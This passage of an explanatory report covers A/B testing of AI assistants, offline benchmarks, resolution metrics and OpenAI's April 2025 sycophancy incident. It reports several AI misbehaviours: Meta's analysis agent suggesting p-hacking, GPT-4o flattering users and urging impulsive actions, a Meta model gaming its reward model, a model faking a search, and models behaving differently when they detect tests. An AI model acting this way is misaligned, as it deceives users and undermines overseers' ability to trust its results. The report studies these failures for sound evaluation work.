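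Small losses can also add up. Five switches in a row, each within a two-point margin, could together lead to a loss of up to ten points. The retailer could guard against this by occasionally comparing the current version with one from a year ago.

### Memory, habits and novelty

Some assistants store facts about a user for later conversations. tianpan.co's *The Agent A/B Test Whose Variants Quietly Shared Long-Term Memory* (2026) gives the example of a test in which both arms read and write the same memory store. The new version seems to win by four points, but the gain fades after release. This is a cautionary example rather than a documented case, but the mechanism is plausible. If two employees of a business customer share an account but are in different arms, the old version may use notes that the new one wrote. The retailer could keep separate memories for each arm or randomise by account.

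Random assignment gives a fair estimate of a change's effect on the people in the test, but the result may not apply to customers who have used the old version for a year. Another post on tianpan.co (2026) argues that users judge later answers by the first ones they received, and that random assignment therefore doesn't work for AI products in the way it does for static pages. That conclusion seems too strong, because the changed expectations of people in the test are part of the effect that the test measures.

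Novelty can make a feature look better at first, because people try it just because it is new, or worse, because they are still learning how it works. The retailer can plot the difference between the arms by the number of days since each customer first saw the new version. If the difference is still shrinking in the fourth week, the test should continue. The retailer should also analyze new customers separately, because they have no habits to unlearn.

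Customers from one test may still behave differently in the next. Reshuffling users between tests spreads these leftover effects evenly across the new arms.

### When the arms affect each other

An A/B test assumes that one user's version doesn't affect another user's result, but shared servers break this assumption. *Late but Valuable* (2026) found that when many requests shared one graphics processor, the model generated each reasoning answer at roughly half the speed. Suppose the retailer tests a version that reasons for longer, and both arms share the same servers. The extra load slows both arms, so that delay doesn't show up in the comparison between them. The delay may be too small to notice when 10% of customers use the new version, but it could be severe after full release.

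Netflix had a similar problem when it lowered video quality to relieve congested networks. APNIC's *Reducing bias of networking A/B tests* (2022) reports that in an ordinary A/B test, the lower-quality traffic had 5% lower throughput and 5–15% longer delays. The measure appeared to make congestion worse because both arms were using the same links. The engineers then applied the limit to one of two similar congested links and compared the links, which showed how the limit reduced congestion. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) explains that small tests are safe but mispredict performance at full scale, and nobody wants to put all traffic on an untested system.

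A shared cache can also let one arm affect the other. If the retailer stores replies to common questions in one cache for both arms, customers on the old version may receive replies that the new version generated, which shrinks the difference between the arms. With separate caches, a version that gets only 5% of the traffic reuses stored replies less often, so it may look slower and more expensive than it would at full scale. A version can also look faster and cheaper in the test than it would at full scale. *Leaky Abstraction In Online Experimentation Platforms* (2017) gives the example of a cache that has room for half of the users but not for all of them, and suggests repeating the test with a different share of traffic.

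Abseil's *Performance Tip of the Week #95* recommends dividing the shared resources between the arms. The retailer could give each arm its own servers, cache and usage quota, and make the arms the same size. If it can't divide the servers, it could pick one version at random each hour and serve it to all customers. The unit of randomisation is then the hour, so four weeks give 672 units, however many customers use the assistant.

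### Changes that arrive together

GitHub Copilot's tests usually changed the model and the client configuration together, according to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026). This is reasonable if the company would only release them together.

To separate the effects of a new model and a new prompt, the retailer can assign each customer to a model and, independently, to a prompt. This creates four groups, and every customer contributes to both comparisons. The retailer can also check whether the new prompt works better with one model than with the other. Detecting this interaction takes about four times as many customers as detecting an average effect of the same size, so a test just large enough to detect the average effects will usually miss an interaction of that size.

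Other teams may also change the product during a test. Google replaced the models behind its design tool partway through a 54-day test of a planning step. In the arm without the planning step, server errors fell from 1.30% before the upgrade to 0.33% after it. Over the whole test, the planning step raised the error rate to 0.80%, compared with 0.76% in the arm without it. This comparison remained fair because both arms received the upgrade. A before-and-after comparison would have made the planning step appear to reduce errors.

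### Letting an AI agent help with the analysis

Meta has built an agent that helps its staff retrieve, check and diagnose experiment results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, November 2026) describes lessons from running it. The language model chooses which procedures to run and their order, but ordinary code computes every number in a report's tables and figures. A report template rejects any report with a missing section or a table that doesn't trace back to one of those computations.

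Of the requests to the agent, 45% asked for results and another 20% concerned diagnostics and health checks, although the team had imagined it making decisions and generating hypotheses automatically. The agent found in ten minutes that a metric was counting some events twice on days when experiment versions rotated, a problem the team says would otherwise have stayed open for a day. Its answers improved when the team removed documents that experts had not checked, because old documentation contradicted itself.

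The worst problem was p-hacking, which means searching through analyses until one looks significant. In some sessions, the agent suggested techniques such as removing days with unfavourable results. Some users asked it whether their change was significant in any seven-day period. Even if a change does nothing, checking four separate weeks gives a 19% chance of at least one "significant" week, and the chance is higher if the seven days can start on any day. An analyst could always do this by hand, but with the agent each attempt takes almost no effort.

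Meta now audits completed sessions for searches of this kind, for exclusions added after users see the data, and for tests extended after they see the results. Daley and colleagues would allow unrestricted searches during debugging but base launch decisions on the metrics, success criteria and duration that the team fixed beforehand. Their report shows that the agent can suggest p-hacking, but they don't say how often it did or whether human analysts do so less.

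Some companies give agents a larger role. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes an agent that designs changes to recommendation systems and tests each round on 10% of live traffic against a control group of equal size. When an agent tests many changes, some will look like improvements by chance, so a new test of the final version seems essential.

### Simulated users

Some teams replace the people in a test with language models that play customers. Simulated customers are cheap, available in any number, and can't be harmed. In *AGENT A/B*, Lu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 simulated customers shop on Amazon's website, half with the usual list of filters and half with a shorter one. Those with the shorter list made more purchases, and the difference was in the same direction in a parallel test with two million people.

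Matching the direction of the effect is weak evidence, since a coin toss would get it right half the time. Lu and colleagues call the difference statistically significant, but their table shows 414 purchases in one arm and 403 in the other, with 500 simulated shoppers in each. A standard test on those counts gives a chi-squared of about 0.8, not the 5.51 they report, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. The simulated shoppers also took about 6 actions per session, compared with 16 for people. Lu and colleagues present the system as a complement to human tests.

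Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) set out two assumptions in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* that must hold for simulated answers to reveal the effect on people. The simulated answer must capture everything about the change that affects the human outcome, and the relationship between simulated and human answers must be the same in the new test as in the data that the team used to learn it.

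The three Spotify researchers tried this on 417 old tests of news headlines in which only one of the two headlines was a question. Real readers clicked less on the questions. GPT-4o mini also predicted fewer clicks on them, but the difference it predicted was only 39% as large as the real one. The two more flexible methods of correcting the predictions with human data from other headlines raised this to between 62% and 68%, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

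Old data can't confirm either assumption for a new kind of change, which is where simulation would save the most. Persson and colleagues conclude that a test on people is correct by design, whereas a test on simulated users is correct only if these assumptions hold. They suggest a small pilot with people, or a larger one if the change is unfamiliar or a wrong decision would be expensive. Long-term outcomes are even harder to estimate from simulation, because the simulated answers have to predict short-term behaviour, which then has to predict whether customers stay.

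A simulator can go wrong in more ways with conversations than with headlines. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 customer service tasks. The models were too cooperative: they gave most of their information at the start, rarely showed real uncertainty, and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake. This inflated the agent's success rate. The models also rated the service more highly than people did, and more capable models were not reliably more realistic.

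The result also depends on which model plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that this choice changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Simulated customers overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. They were least accurate at standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

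These biases may matter less when the retailer is only comparing two versions, if they affect both equally. They probably wouldn't in the test of the clarifying question, because a simulated customer who gives every detail in the first message leaves nothing to clarify, so the new prompt would seem to waste a turn. The retailer could still use simulated customers to find broken versions quickly and to rehearse dangerous situations, such as the damaged battery, but not to find out whether real customers will give up, complain or come back.

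### Consent and the ethics of testing on users

In 2012, Facebook altered the emotional content of nearly 700,000 people's news feeds for a week to see how this affected their own posts. It relied on its general terms of use and did not ask them for consent to the experiment. The results caused an outcry in 2014, partly because users had no chance to opt out. Most product tests change something far less sensitive, but almost none ask for specific consent.

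There is a good argument for running A/B tests without asking each customer for consent. A company may change its prompt at any time, and releasing an untested change to everyone exposes more people to any problems than testing it on half of them. Asking for consent would also limit the test to volunteers, who may differ from other customers. But this argument covers only changes that the company would be willing to release to everyone and honestly believes might be better. It doesn't justify making replies worse to measure how many customers leave, or removing a safety warning for half of them to see whether sales rise.

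Medical trials now have rules for stopping when one treatment proves worse, but in a survey that Pocock reported in 1978, 22 of 38 cancer trials had none. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, recommends reviewing results as they accumulate, ideally through an independent committee, and describes interim checks for harm. A prompt test rarely needs a committee, but if it affects money, health or people in distress, someone outside the product team should approve it in advance and have the power to stop it.

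The retailer could tell customers in plain language that it tests different versions and let them opt out. It should also keep some rules the same in both arms, such as who is entitled to a refund, because two customers with the same broken headset have the same claim.

Staff are in a weaker position than customers because they can rarely switch products or refuse a tool their employer provides. If a test gives half of a support team a worse assistant, the company should at least leave the test period out of those employees' performance reviews.

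## Do offline tests predict what happens in live experiments?

An A/B test takes weeks and thousands of users, so a team with dozens of possible changes has to choose which ones to test. Offline scores can guide that choice only if changes that score well also tend to do well with users. Few companies have published enough results to check this, but Microsoft's November 2026 report *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* gives offline and live results for a long series of versions of one product.

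Copilot's inline suggestions propose a programmer's next edit as they type, and the programmer can accept, dismiss or ignore each one. Microsoft used to run three models for this, one to complete code at the cursor, one to suggest edits nearby and one to suggest edits further away. It combined them in two phases, first merging the two editing models and then adding completion. Microsoft wanted a faster, simpler system with equally good suggestions.

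### From benchmark to A/B test

Microsoft used five offline benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it does |
|---|---|
| Simulation Tests | Replays recorded editing sessions and compares the model's suggestions with ones that people have scored |
| Augmented HumanEval | Removes part of a program, has the model fill the gap, and runs tests on the result |
| Output View Kind | Counts the kinds of edit the model suggests and how often it suggests nothing |
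| Pseudo-Online Evaluation | Uses an LLM judge to assess new suggestions at moments when programmers accepted or rejected an earlier one |
| Qualitative Must-Haves | Checks 19 cases based on serious mistakes that staff found |

By the end of the first phase, Microsoft was starting with the cheapest test, running the 19 cases on snapshots of a model in training. It then ran the other four benchmarks on the best snapshots and had staff use those that passed. In all, 24 candidates reached an A/B test. Microsoft stopped four of these tests early, mostly because interim results were clearly bad, and the other 20 ran to the end.

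The live metrics included the number of suggestions shown, accepted, dismissed and ignored per user, and the time to display a suggestion. Microsoft also counted the characters that users accepted and had not reverted 30 seconds or five minutes later.

The final candidate of the first phase cut time to display by 6.77% and the model's output tokens by 58.93%. No quality measure got significantly worse, but dismissals rose by 16%, with a confidence interval from a 3% fall to a 35% rise.

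### The same model in a different client

At the start of the second phase, Microsoft tried removing the separate completion model and using the first-phase model for completion as well. The first-phase model had passed 92% of the single-line completion tests, but accepted suggestions per user fell by 22.45% after the change.

Further training raised the model's scores on all three sets of completion tests, including from 75.9% to 82.3% on multi-line gaps. Microsoft then tested the new model twice against the previous pair of models. In the second test, it also changed the client, the part of the editor that requests and displays suggestions.

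| Change from the previous system | New model alone | New model and client changes |
|---|---|---|
| Time to display | −10.82% | −11.00% |
| Accepted suggestions | +2.92% | +4.43% |
| Dismissed suggestions | +12.24% | −10.06% |
| Characters retained after 30 seconds | −13.27% | −3.25% |

The results don't establish that the client turned a 12% rise in dismissals into a 10% fall. Microsoft reports 12 metrics, so the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004, and the p-values for dismissals, 0.049 and 0.045, are both above that. The new model's loss of retained characters remains significant, with a p-value of 0.0005. The two columns also come from separate experiments, so the difference between them isn't a randomised comparison.

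Better evidence comes from an experiment in which both groups had the same model. For one group, the client stopped suggestions programmers had ignored from reappearing in another form. This change alone cut dismissals by 22.40%, far too much to be chance, although suggestions took about 4% longer to appear.

A benchmark that grades only the model's suggestions would give both groups the same score, so teams should test the model inside the product wherever they can. The retailer's tests should include the chat window, the waiting time and the button for reaching a person.

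In the second round of experiments, two candidates passed the offline benchmarks and had acceptable live metrics, but further testing by staff showed that they made suggestions too often, put code in the wrong place and duplicated existing code. Microsoft created the set of 19 cases in response.

Microsoft also surveyed about 200 of the most active users given the second-phase model in an internal experiment. Of the 25 who replied, 22 noticed no difference, three thought the suggestions had improved, and none thought they had got worse. This fits Microsoft's aim of changing the system without harming quality, but it is weak evidence because the respondents knew they were in an experiment and were comparing one week with their memory of earlier weeks. Even if they had been a random sample, up to 11% of users could have noticed a decline. Sixteen respondents described problems or improvements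 they wanted, and six of those complained about how the editor behaved, for example when a suggestion took over the Tab key.

### Why 20 experiments don't settle the question

Microsoft compared offline scores with live results across the 20 completed experiments. It analyzed the two phases separately because their control groups differed, which left 8 to 10 experiments for most comparisons. None of the correlations it displayed was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

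The most promising benchmark was the Pseudo-Online Evaluation. Candidates with a higher ratio of predicted acceptances to predicted rejections tended to have fewer dismissals. The rank correlation, which can range from −1 to 1, was −0.71 in the first phase and −0.45 in the second. The second had a 95% interval of −0.92 to +0.34, so the data are compatible with anything from a very strong relationship to none.

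Models with higher total scores on the Simulation Tests showed more suggestions but also had more dismissed. The benchmark may partly reward models for making more suggestions, whether or not programmers want them.

Ten experiments are too few to show that offline tests are useless. With that sample size, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63 to be statistically significant, even without any correction. If the true correlation were 0.5, ten experiments would have only about a 30% chance of detecting it. A team would need about 29 experiments for an 80% chance.

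The candidates had also passed offline tests, so the comparison leaves out the bad models that those tests correctly rejected. Suppose an offline score has a correlation of 0.6 with live results across all candidates, but only the top fifth reach an A/B test. Among those, the correlation drops to about 0.33. Noise in the live results and changes to the client between experiments weaken it further.

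The results also do not show that the benchmarks predict live performance. Some correlations changed sign between the phases. Microsoft had also used the Pseudo-Online examples to tune the grader that trained its models, so a high score on that benchmark may partly reflect the tuning.

### Why the winning candidate looks better than it is

Microsoft's results for the models it released come from the same experiments it used to choose them. This tends to exaggerate the benefits, because a model is more likely to be chosen if chance favoured it in its test.

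Suppose ten candidates are all exactly as good as the current version, and each experiment measures the change in dismissals with a standard error of five percentage points, about the precision of Microsoft's final test. On average, the best of the ten will seem to cut dismissals by about 7.7%, even though none has any real effect. Microsoft weighed several metrics together and improved its candidates as it went, so its bias is probably smaller. Still, a good deal of the reported 10.06% fall could be due to chance.

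The first phase's speed gain is much more reliable. Its standard error was about one point, so if all 14 candidates were equally fast, noise would make the best one look only about 1.7% faster on average, compared with the 6.77% that Microsoft measured.

The usual remedy is to test the winner again on new users and report only the second result. That result doesn't have the same bias, because the team chose the winner before seeing the new data.

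### Studies with more comparisons

Meta has published a larger test of whether offline scores predict live results. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) compared 489 pairs of assistant versions from 27 A/B tests. They trained a classifier to estimate whether a user would return within six hours, and used it to score each version's replies to a fixed set of prompts. They fitted a formula to earlier experiments to predict the change in engagement from the difference in scores and three other facts about the versions. They then applied the formula, unchanged, to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments.

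| | Raw classifier score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Definite predictions | 72 | 75 |
| Matched a significant live result | 24 | 58 |
| Opposite to a significant live result | 31 | 0 |
| No significant live difference | 17 | 17 |

The adjusted score predicted 85% of the 68 significant differences found in the live experiments (its recall), and the experiments confirmed 77% of the differences it predicted (its precision). On another set of comparisons, it did much better than five other offline evaluators used at Meta, the best of which had a precision of 44% and a recall of 49%.

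Most of the improvement came from accounting for whether the new version's model belonged to a more or less capable tier than the old one. When the tiers differed, the raw score predicted the wrong direction in 31 of 35 comparisons. When they were the same, the adjusted score was right in 25 of 42 definite predictions, barely better than the raw score's 23 of 40. But Meta mainly uses the score to compare training snapshots and system prompts, mostly within one tier. Many of the 113 comparisons also share a control group, so they provide less information than 113 separate experiments would. Li and colleagues recommend using the score to choose what to test, but not to decide what to launch.

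A high rate of agreement with live experiments can be weak evidence that an offline test predicts their results. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) had AI agents play customers in 67 past marketing experiments at Amazon. The agents predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 70% of them, while always guessing that the change would help would have been right in 57%. Most of the effects were so small that repeating the real experiment would give the same direction only about 69% of the time. Because the range between 57% and 69% is narrow and the agents leaned towards predicting success, Hut and Masoero don't treat the 70% as clear evidence that the agents can predict anything.

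A more favourable result comes from *A/B Agent*, the system that designs changes to recommendation software. An independent LLM judge scored its proposals, and the scores correlated with the live results at 0.67. Given one proposal that helped and one that did harm, the judge would score the helpful one higher about 87% of the time.

Offline tests may predict better when they use real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted several kinds of misbehaviour. They compared these rates with the rates after release, but did not run an A/B test. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the categories that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult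 prompts, replaying conversations was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst error was in predicting how often a model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live service.

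### How live use differs from a test set

In live use, one answer often affects the next question, which doesn't happen in a fixed test. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for JetBrains' programming tools that blocks requests for suggestions that a user is unlikely to accept. The filter was set to block about 20% of requests, but the number of suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. A programmer who gets no suggestion probably keeps typing, which triggers another request.

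The model may also receive different information in live use than in an offline test. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, found that the same model can answer the same benchmark question differently in a blank session and in a real user's account, where earlier conversations influence the reply. Models can often distinguish tests from real use, and may behave differently when they detect a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell test transcripts from real ones, it classified at least 98.9% of conventional tests and about 5% of real conversations as tests.

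An offline score can also predict one live outcome but be misleading about another. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) reports an experiment at the retailer OTTO with a product recommender, not a language model. Versions that scored higher on one common offline measure got more clicks, but a smaller share of those clicks led to a purchase. A team therefore can't tell whether a benchmark predicts success until it decides which live outcome counts as success.

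### What offline tests are good for

Offline tests are good at showing that a change helps one task and damages another, as in Commey's January 2026 study of generic prompt improvements. Besides the cited answers described earlier, the study tested two small models on 30 cases of extracting data in a strict format and 30 of following instructions. It compared five prompts, and three are shown here with the number of cases passed.

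| Model and prompt | Extraction | Cited answers | Instructions | Total out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, original | 4 | 26 | 20 | 50 |
| Qwen 2.5, generic rules added | 22 | 9 | 17 | 48 |
| Qwen 2.5, full new system prompt | 30 | 16 | 19 | 65 |
| Llama 3, original | 0 | 19 | 20 | 39 |
| Llama 3, generic rules added | 2 | 22 | 20 | 44 |
| Llama 3, full new system prompt | 28 | 16 | 24 | 68 |

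The generic rules greatly improved Qwen's extraction and made its cited answers much worse, but barely changed its total. The full system prompt raised both models' totals a lot, so a team that looked only at the total would release it, even though both models gave fewer acceptable cited answers.

The study had no live users and ran each case only once per prompt. Many of its cases came from templates, and its automatic checks looked for citation marks and expected words without testing whether the sources supported the answer. Still, the drop from 26 to 9 passing cases is too large to be explained by which cases happened to be in the set, since the 95% intervals for the two pass rates (70% to 95% and 17% to 48%) don't overlap.

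Some offline tests are useful even if they don't predict user behaviour. If the retailer's rules forbid refunds above $100, a version that issues one in a test is faulty, even if customers would like it. Microsoft was right to keep its 19 test cases, even though their results had almost no correlation with its live metrics, because they catch known mistakes that an average over thousands of users can hide.

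The retailer can use its own A/B tests to check scores that are meant to predict what users will do. Before each test, it should record which version the offline score favours and by how much, then compare this with the live result. It should also test some safe candidates with mediocre scores, because results from high scorers alone are weak evidence of whether the score works. At one experiment a month, it would take more than two years to reach the 29 experiments needed to detect a correlation of 0.5.

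## Which metrics show that the application helps its users?

An offline test can at best predict a live metric, and many live metrics measure how much people use an application, not whether it helps them. Metrics form a chain from activity to task success to the outcome, which is the change in someone's life or work that the application exists to produce. Activity is easy to count within hours, task success is harder to judge, and the outcome may take weeks to appear.

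| | Retail assistant | AI tutor | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Messages, ratings | Minutes of practice, messages | Suggestions accepted |
| Task success | The right refund goes out | The student solves the exercise with help | The code passes its tests |
| Outcome | The customer has her money or a working headset | The student does better on an exam without AI | The software works and took less time to build |

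When the metric in one row rises, the metric in the next often does not. In one of Microsoft's Copilot tests, accepted suggestions rose slightly while the amount of text users kept fell. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials of an AI literacy platform in which human helpers raised pupils' engagement by 71–80%. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that the extra use did not raise achievement, perhaps because it still came to only a few minutes a week.

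Activity can also fall while success rises. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports a trial with more than 6,000 middle-school students. Those with AI help attempted fewer questions but answered them more accurately, so a dashboard that counted attempts would have shown a decline.

Task success also does not always lead to good outcomes. Oreopoulos and Low cite a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems, then did worse on exams taken without it. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. Showing that the application caused a good outcome requires a comparison group, because a customer who received a refund through it might have got the refund just as quickly by phone.

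### What counts as a solved problem

Customer service teams commonly use five measures:

- Containment rate: the share of conversations that end without a member of staff taking part.
- Resolution rate: the share of conversations in which the assistant solved the customer's problem, by whatever rule the vendor uses to infer this.
- Repeat contact rate: the share of customers who come back about the same problem within a set period, such as seven days.
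- Satisfaction: the average rating, or the share of good ratings, in a survey after the conversation.
- Cost per resolved case: the total cost of the assistant and the staff, divided by the number of problems they solved.

Leading vendors count a good deal of customer silence as success in the resolution rate, the metric that sounds closest to an outcome. Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by its assistant, Fin. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that a resolution occurs when the customer confirms that Fin's last answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second case an "assumed resolution". The deployer therefore pays when a frustrated customer simply leaves, but not when Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person. When Fin runs on another company's help desk, it records an assumed resolution after 24 hours of silence.

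Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. That rule seems to leave out customers who phone or start a new chat, and in August 2026 someone asked on Intercom's forum how other teams deal with this (*Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, 2026). In another post, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, an Intercom customer checked 16 conversations that Fin had marked as resolved and judged nine of them unsolved. Sixteen conversations at one dissatisfied company don't show the general rate, but any deployer can run the same check in an afternoon.

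Intercom's treatment of clarifying questions could also distort an A/B test. If Fin asks a question and the customer never replies, the conversation counts as abandoned. Suppose the retailer tests its clarifying question with this metric, and 5% of customers leave after the assistant's first message whichever version they get. Their conversations count as resolved under the old prompt, because the first message is an answer, but as abandoned under the new prompt, because it is a question. This alone lowers the new prompt's measured resolution rate by five percentage points, more than the two-point improvement the retailer hoped to detect.

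Zendesk separates two kinds of resolution. In a contained resolution, the assistant handles a meaningful request without human involvement or follow-up. In a verified resolution, further signals confirm that the result was complete and satisfactory. Zendesk's headline rate included only verified resolutions until 18 May 2026 and now includes both (*Announcing changes to AI agent reporting*, 2026). With 4,000 verified and 1,500 contained resolutions in 10,000 conversations, the rate would rise from 40% to 55% with no change in the service. Zendesk warned customers about the increase and still bills only for verified resolutions. It also recalculated up to two years of past figures, so the increase won't appear on charts, but the figures will no longer match reports customers saved earlier.

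Verification also has limits. Earlier Zendesk documentation describes an AI model that checks, after 72 hours of inactivity, whether the assistant's response was relevant. An answer based on last year's refund policy could pass this check even if the policy has since changed.

Because the definitions differ, buyers can't compare vendors' resolution rates. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) reports an average resolution rate of 67% across its customers, under a rule that counts a customer's silence as a resolution. The announcement also extends Intercom's charges to "outcomes", which include planned handovers to staff. Charging for these handovers is reasonable, since the assistant may have done useful work first, but a handover isn't an outcome in the sense used here because the customer's problem may still be unsolved.

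### More containment, fewer solved problems

Suppose the retailer makes the button for reaching a person harder to find. Suppose also that a conversation costs $1 if the assistant handles it alone and $8 if staff take over.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with a problem | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Handled by the assistant alone | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| Solved by the assistant | 4,800 | 4,900 |
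| Passed to staff | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Solved by staff | 3,600 | 2,700 |
| Containment rate | 60% | 70% |
| Total solved | 8,400 | 7,600 |
| Total cost | $38,000 | $31,000 |
| Cost per solved problem | $4.52 | $4.08 |

Containment rises by ten points because the assistant keeps 1,000 more cases. It solves 100 more problems than before, but staff would have solved 900 of those cases, so 800 more customers are left with unsolved problems. If those customers leave without saying anything, a rule that treats silence as success will count their cases as resolved.

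Cost per solved problem also falls, because giving up on customers with difficult problems costs little. The retailer should therefore judge the change by the share of all customers whose problem someone solved, which drops from 84% to 76%.

The retailer could measure that share by asking a random sample of customers a week later whether their problem is solved. About 390 answers per arm would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size. The retailer can also check the payment ledger and count repeat contacts across chat, email and phone. If half of the customers with unsolved problems contact the retailer again within a week, the repeat contact rate rises from 8% to 12%. A low rate is weaker evidence, because some customers give up and buy their next headset elsewhere.

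*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), an influential early study, measured how many problems customer support agents resolved per hour, which is closer to success than containment is. It followed 5,172 human agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Access to the assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers mostly had to compare agents who received it at different times. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because the assistant was an early one and a person approved every reply. It's still a good model for measurement, since a count of messages per hour would have missed the drop in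 quality among the most experienced agents.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Customer ratings also have a weakness, although they seem to avoid these problems because they come from the people the application is supposed to help. OpenAI discovered this weakness in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

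OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the user ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable replies.

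Before release, the new model generally did well in offline tests, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to it at length, a step it calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers were concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it.

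The company then had to decide whether to hold back the update solely because testers were uneasy about it. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

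The A/B test would have failed even with more users. OpenAI's A/B tests measure ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. If people tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings will produce flattery, and flattering answers will also score well in a test based on ratings. A test ten times as large would have estimated more precisely how much people liked the model, and would have made the decision to launch look even safer.

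In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on giving too much weight to short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with users who enjoy flattery at first but later tire of it. It would do less for someone who quits a job with the model's encouragement and remains pleased with the advice.

OpenAI also changed its launch process:

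- Problems with behaviour, such as hallucination, deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch. This applies even if the evidence is a rough measure or testers' impressions and the A/B results are good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Interactive testing by experts carries more weight.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
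- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

### Engagement as the goal

Meta has gone further than most companies in making user activity the explicit goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users can create characters and chat with them for entertainment or company.

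After the public launch in July 2024, Meta deployed eight versions and ran a seven-day A/B test of each, typically with 10% of traffic in each arm. The report defines engagement breadth as the average share of periods in the test during which a user engaged at all. If the period is a day, someone who chats on three of the seven days contributes 3/7. Engagement depth is the average total activity among users who were active at least once. Seven of the eight versions raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

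Depth can mislead because the new version can change which users are in the average. Suppose that half of 100 active users send 20 messages a week and the other half send two, for an average of 11. If the new version drives away 25 of the light users, the average rises 27%, to 14, although nobody sends more messages. Breadth would fall, so it makes sense that Meta reports both metrics.

Version 12 was the exception. Meta trains reward models to predict which of two replies people will find more engaging, and trains the chat model to score well on them. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored version 12's reply above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, a higher share than for any successful version. On conversations from internal testers, the share was 43.7%. In the live test, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. The chat model had learned to score well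 on the reward model without becoming more engaging, and its use of emojis had also risen sharply. Meta now treats a share above 65% as a warning.

The problems that Nie and colleagues found with ratings resemble OpenAI's. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so a model that learns from those ratings becomes more sycophantic. Users also tend to wait for the final answer before giving a thumbs-up, so ratings favour long answers over clarifying questions. The same bias would affect ratings of the retailer's clarifying question. Meta still uses predicted ratings to help select training examples, but decided they were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

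Meta justifies measuring engagement on the grounds that social conversation has few right answers. A company can test a coding assistant against known solutions, but the aims of a companion character are subjective, and a benchmark can't show whether real people want to talk to it. Randomised tests on real users at least let the company measure progress. Nie and colleagues also argue that pursuing engagement need not ruin other qualities. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

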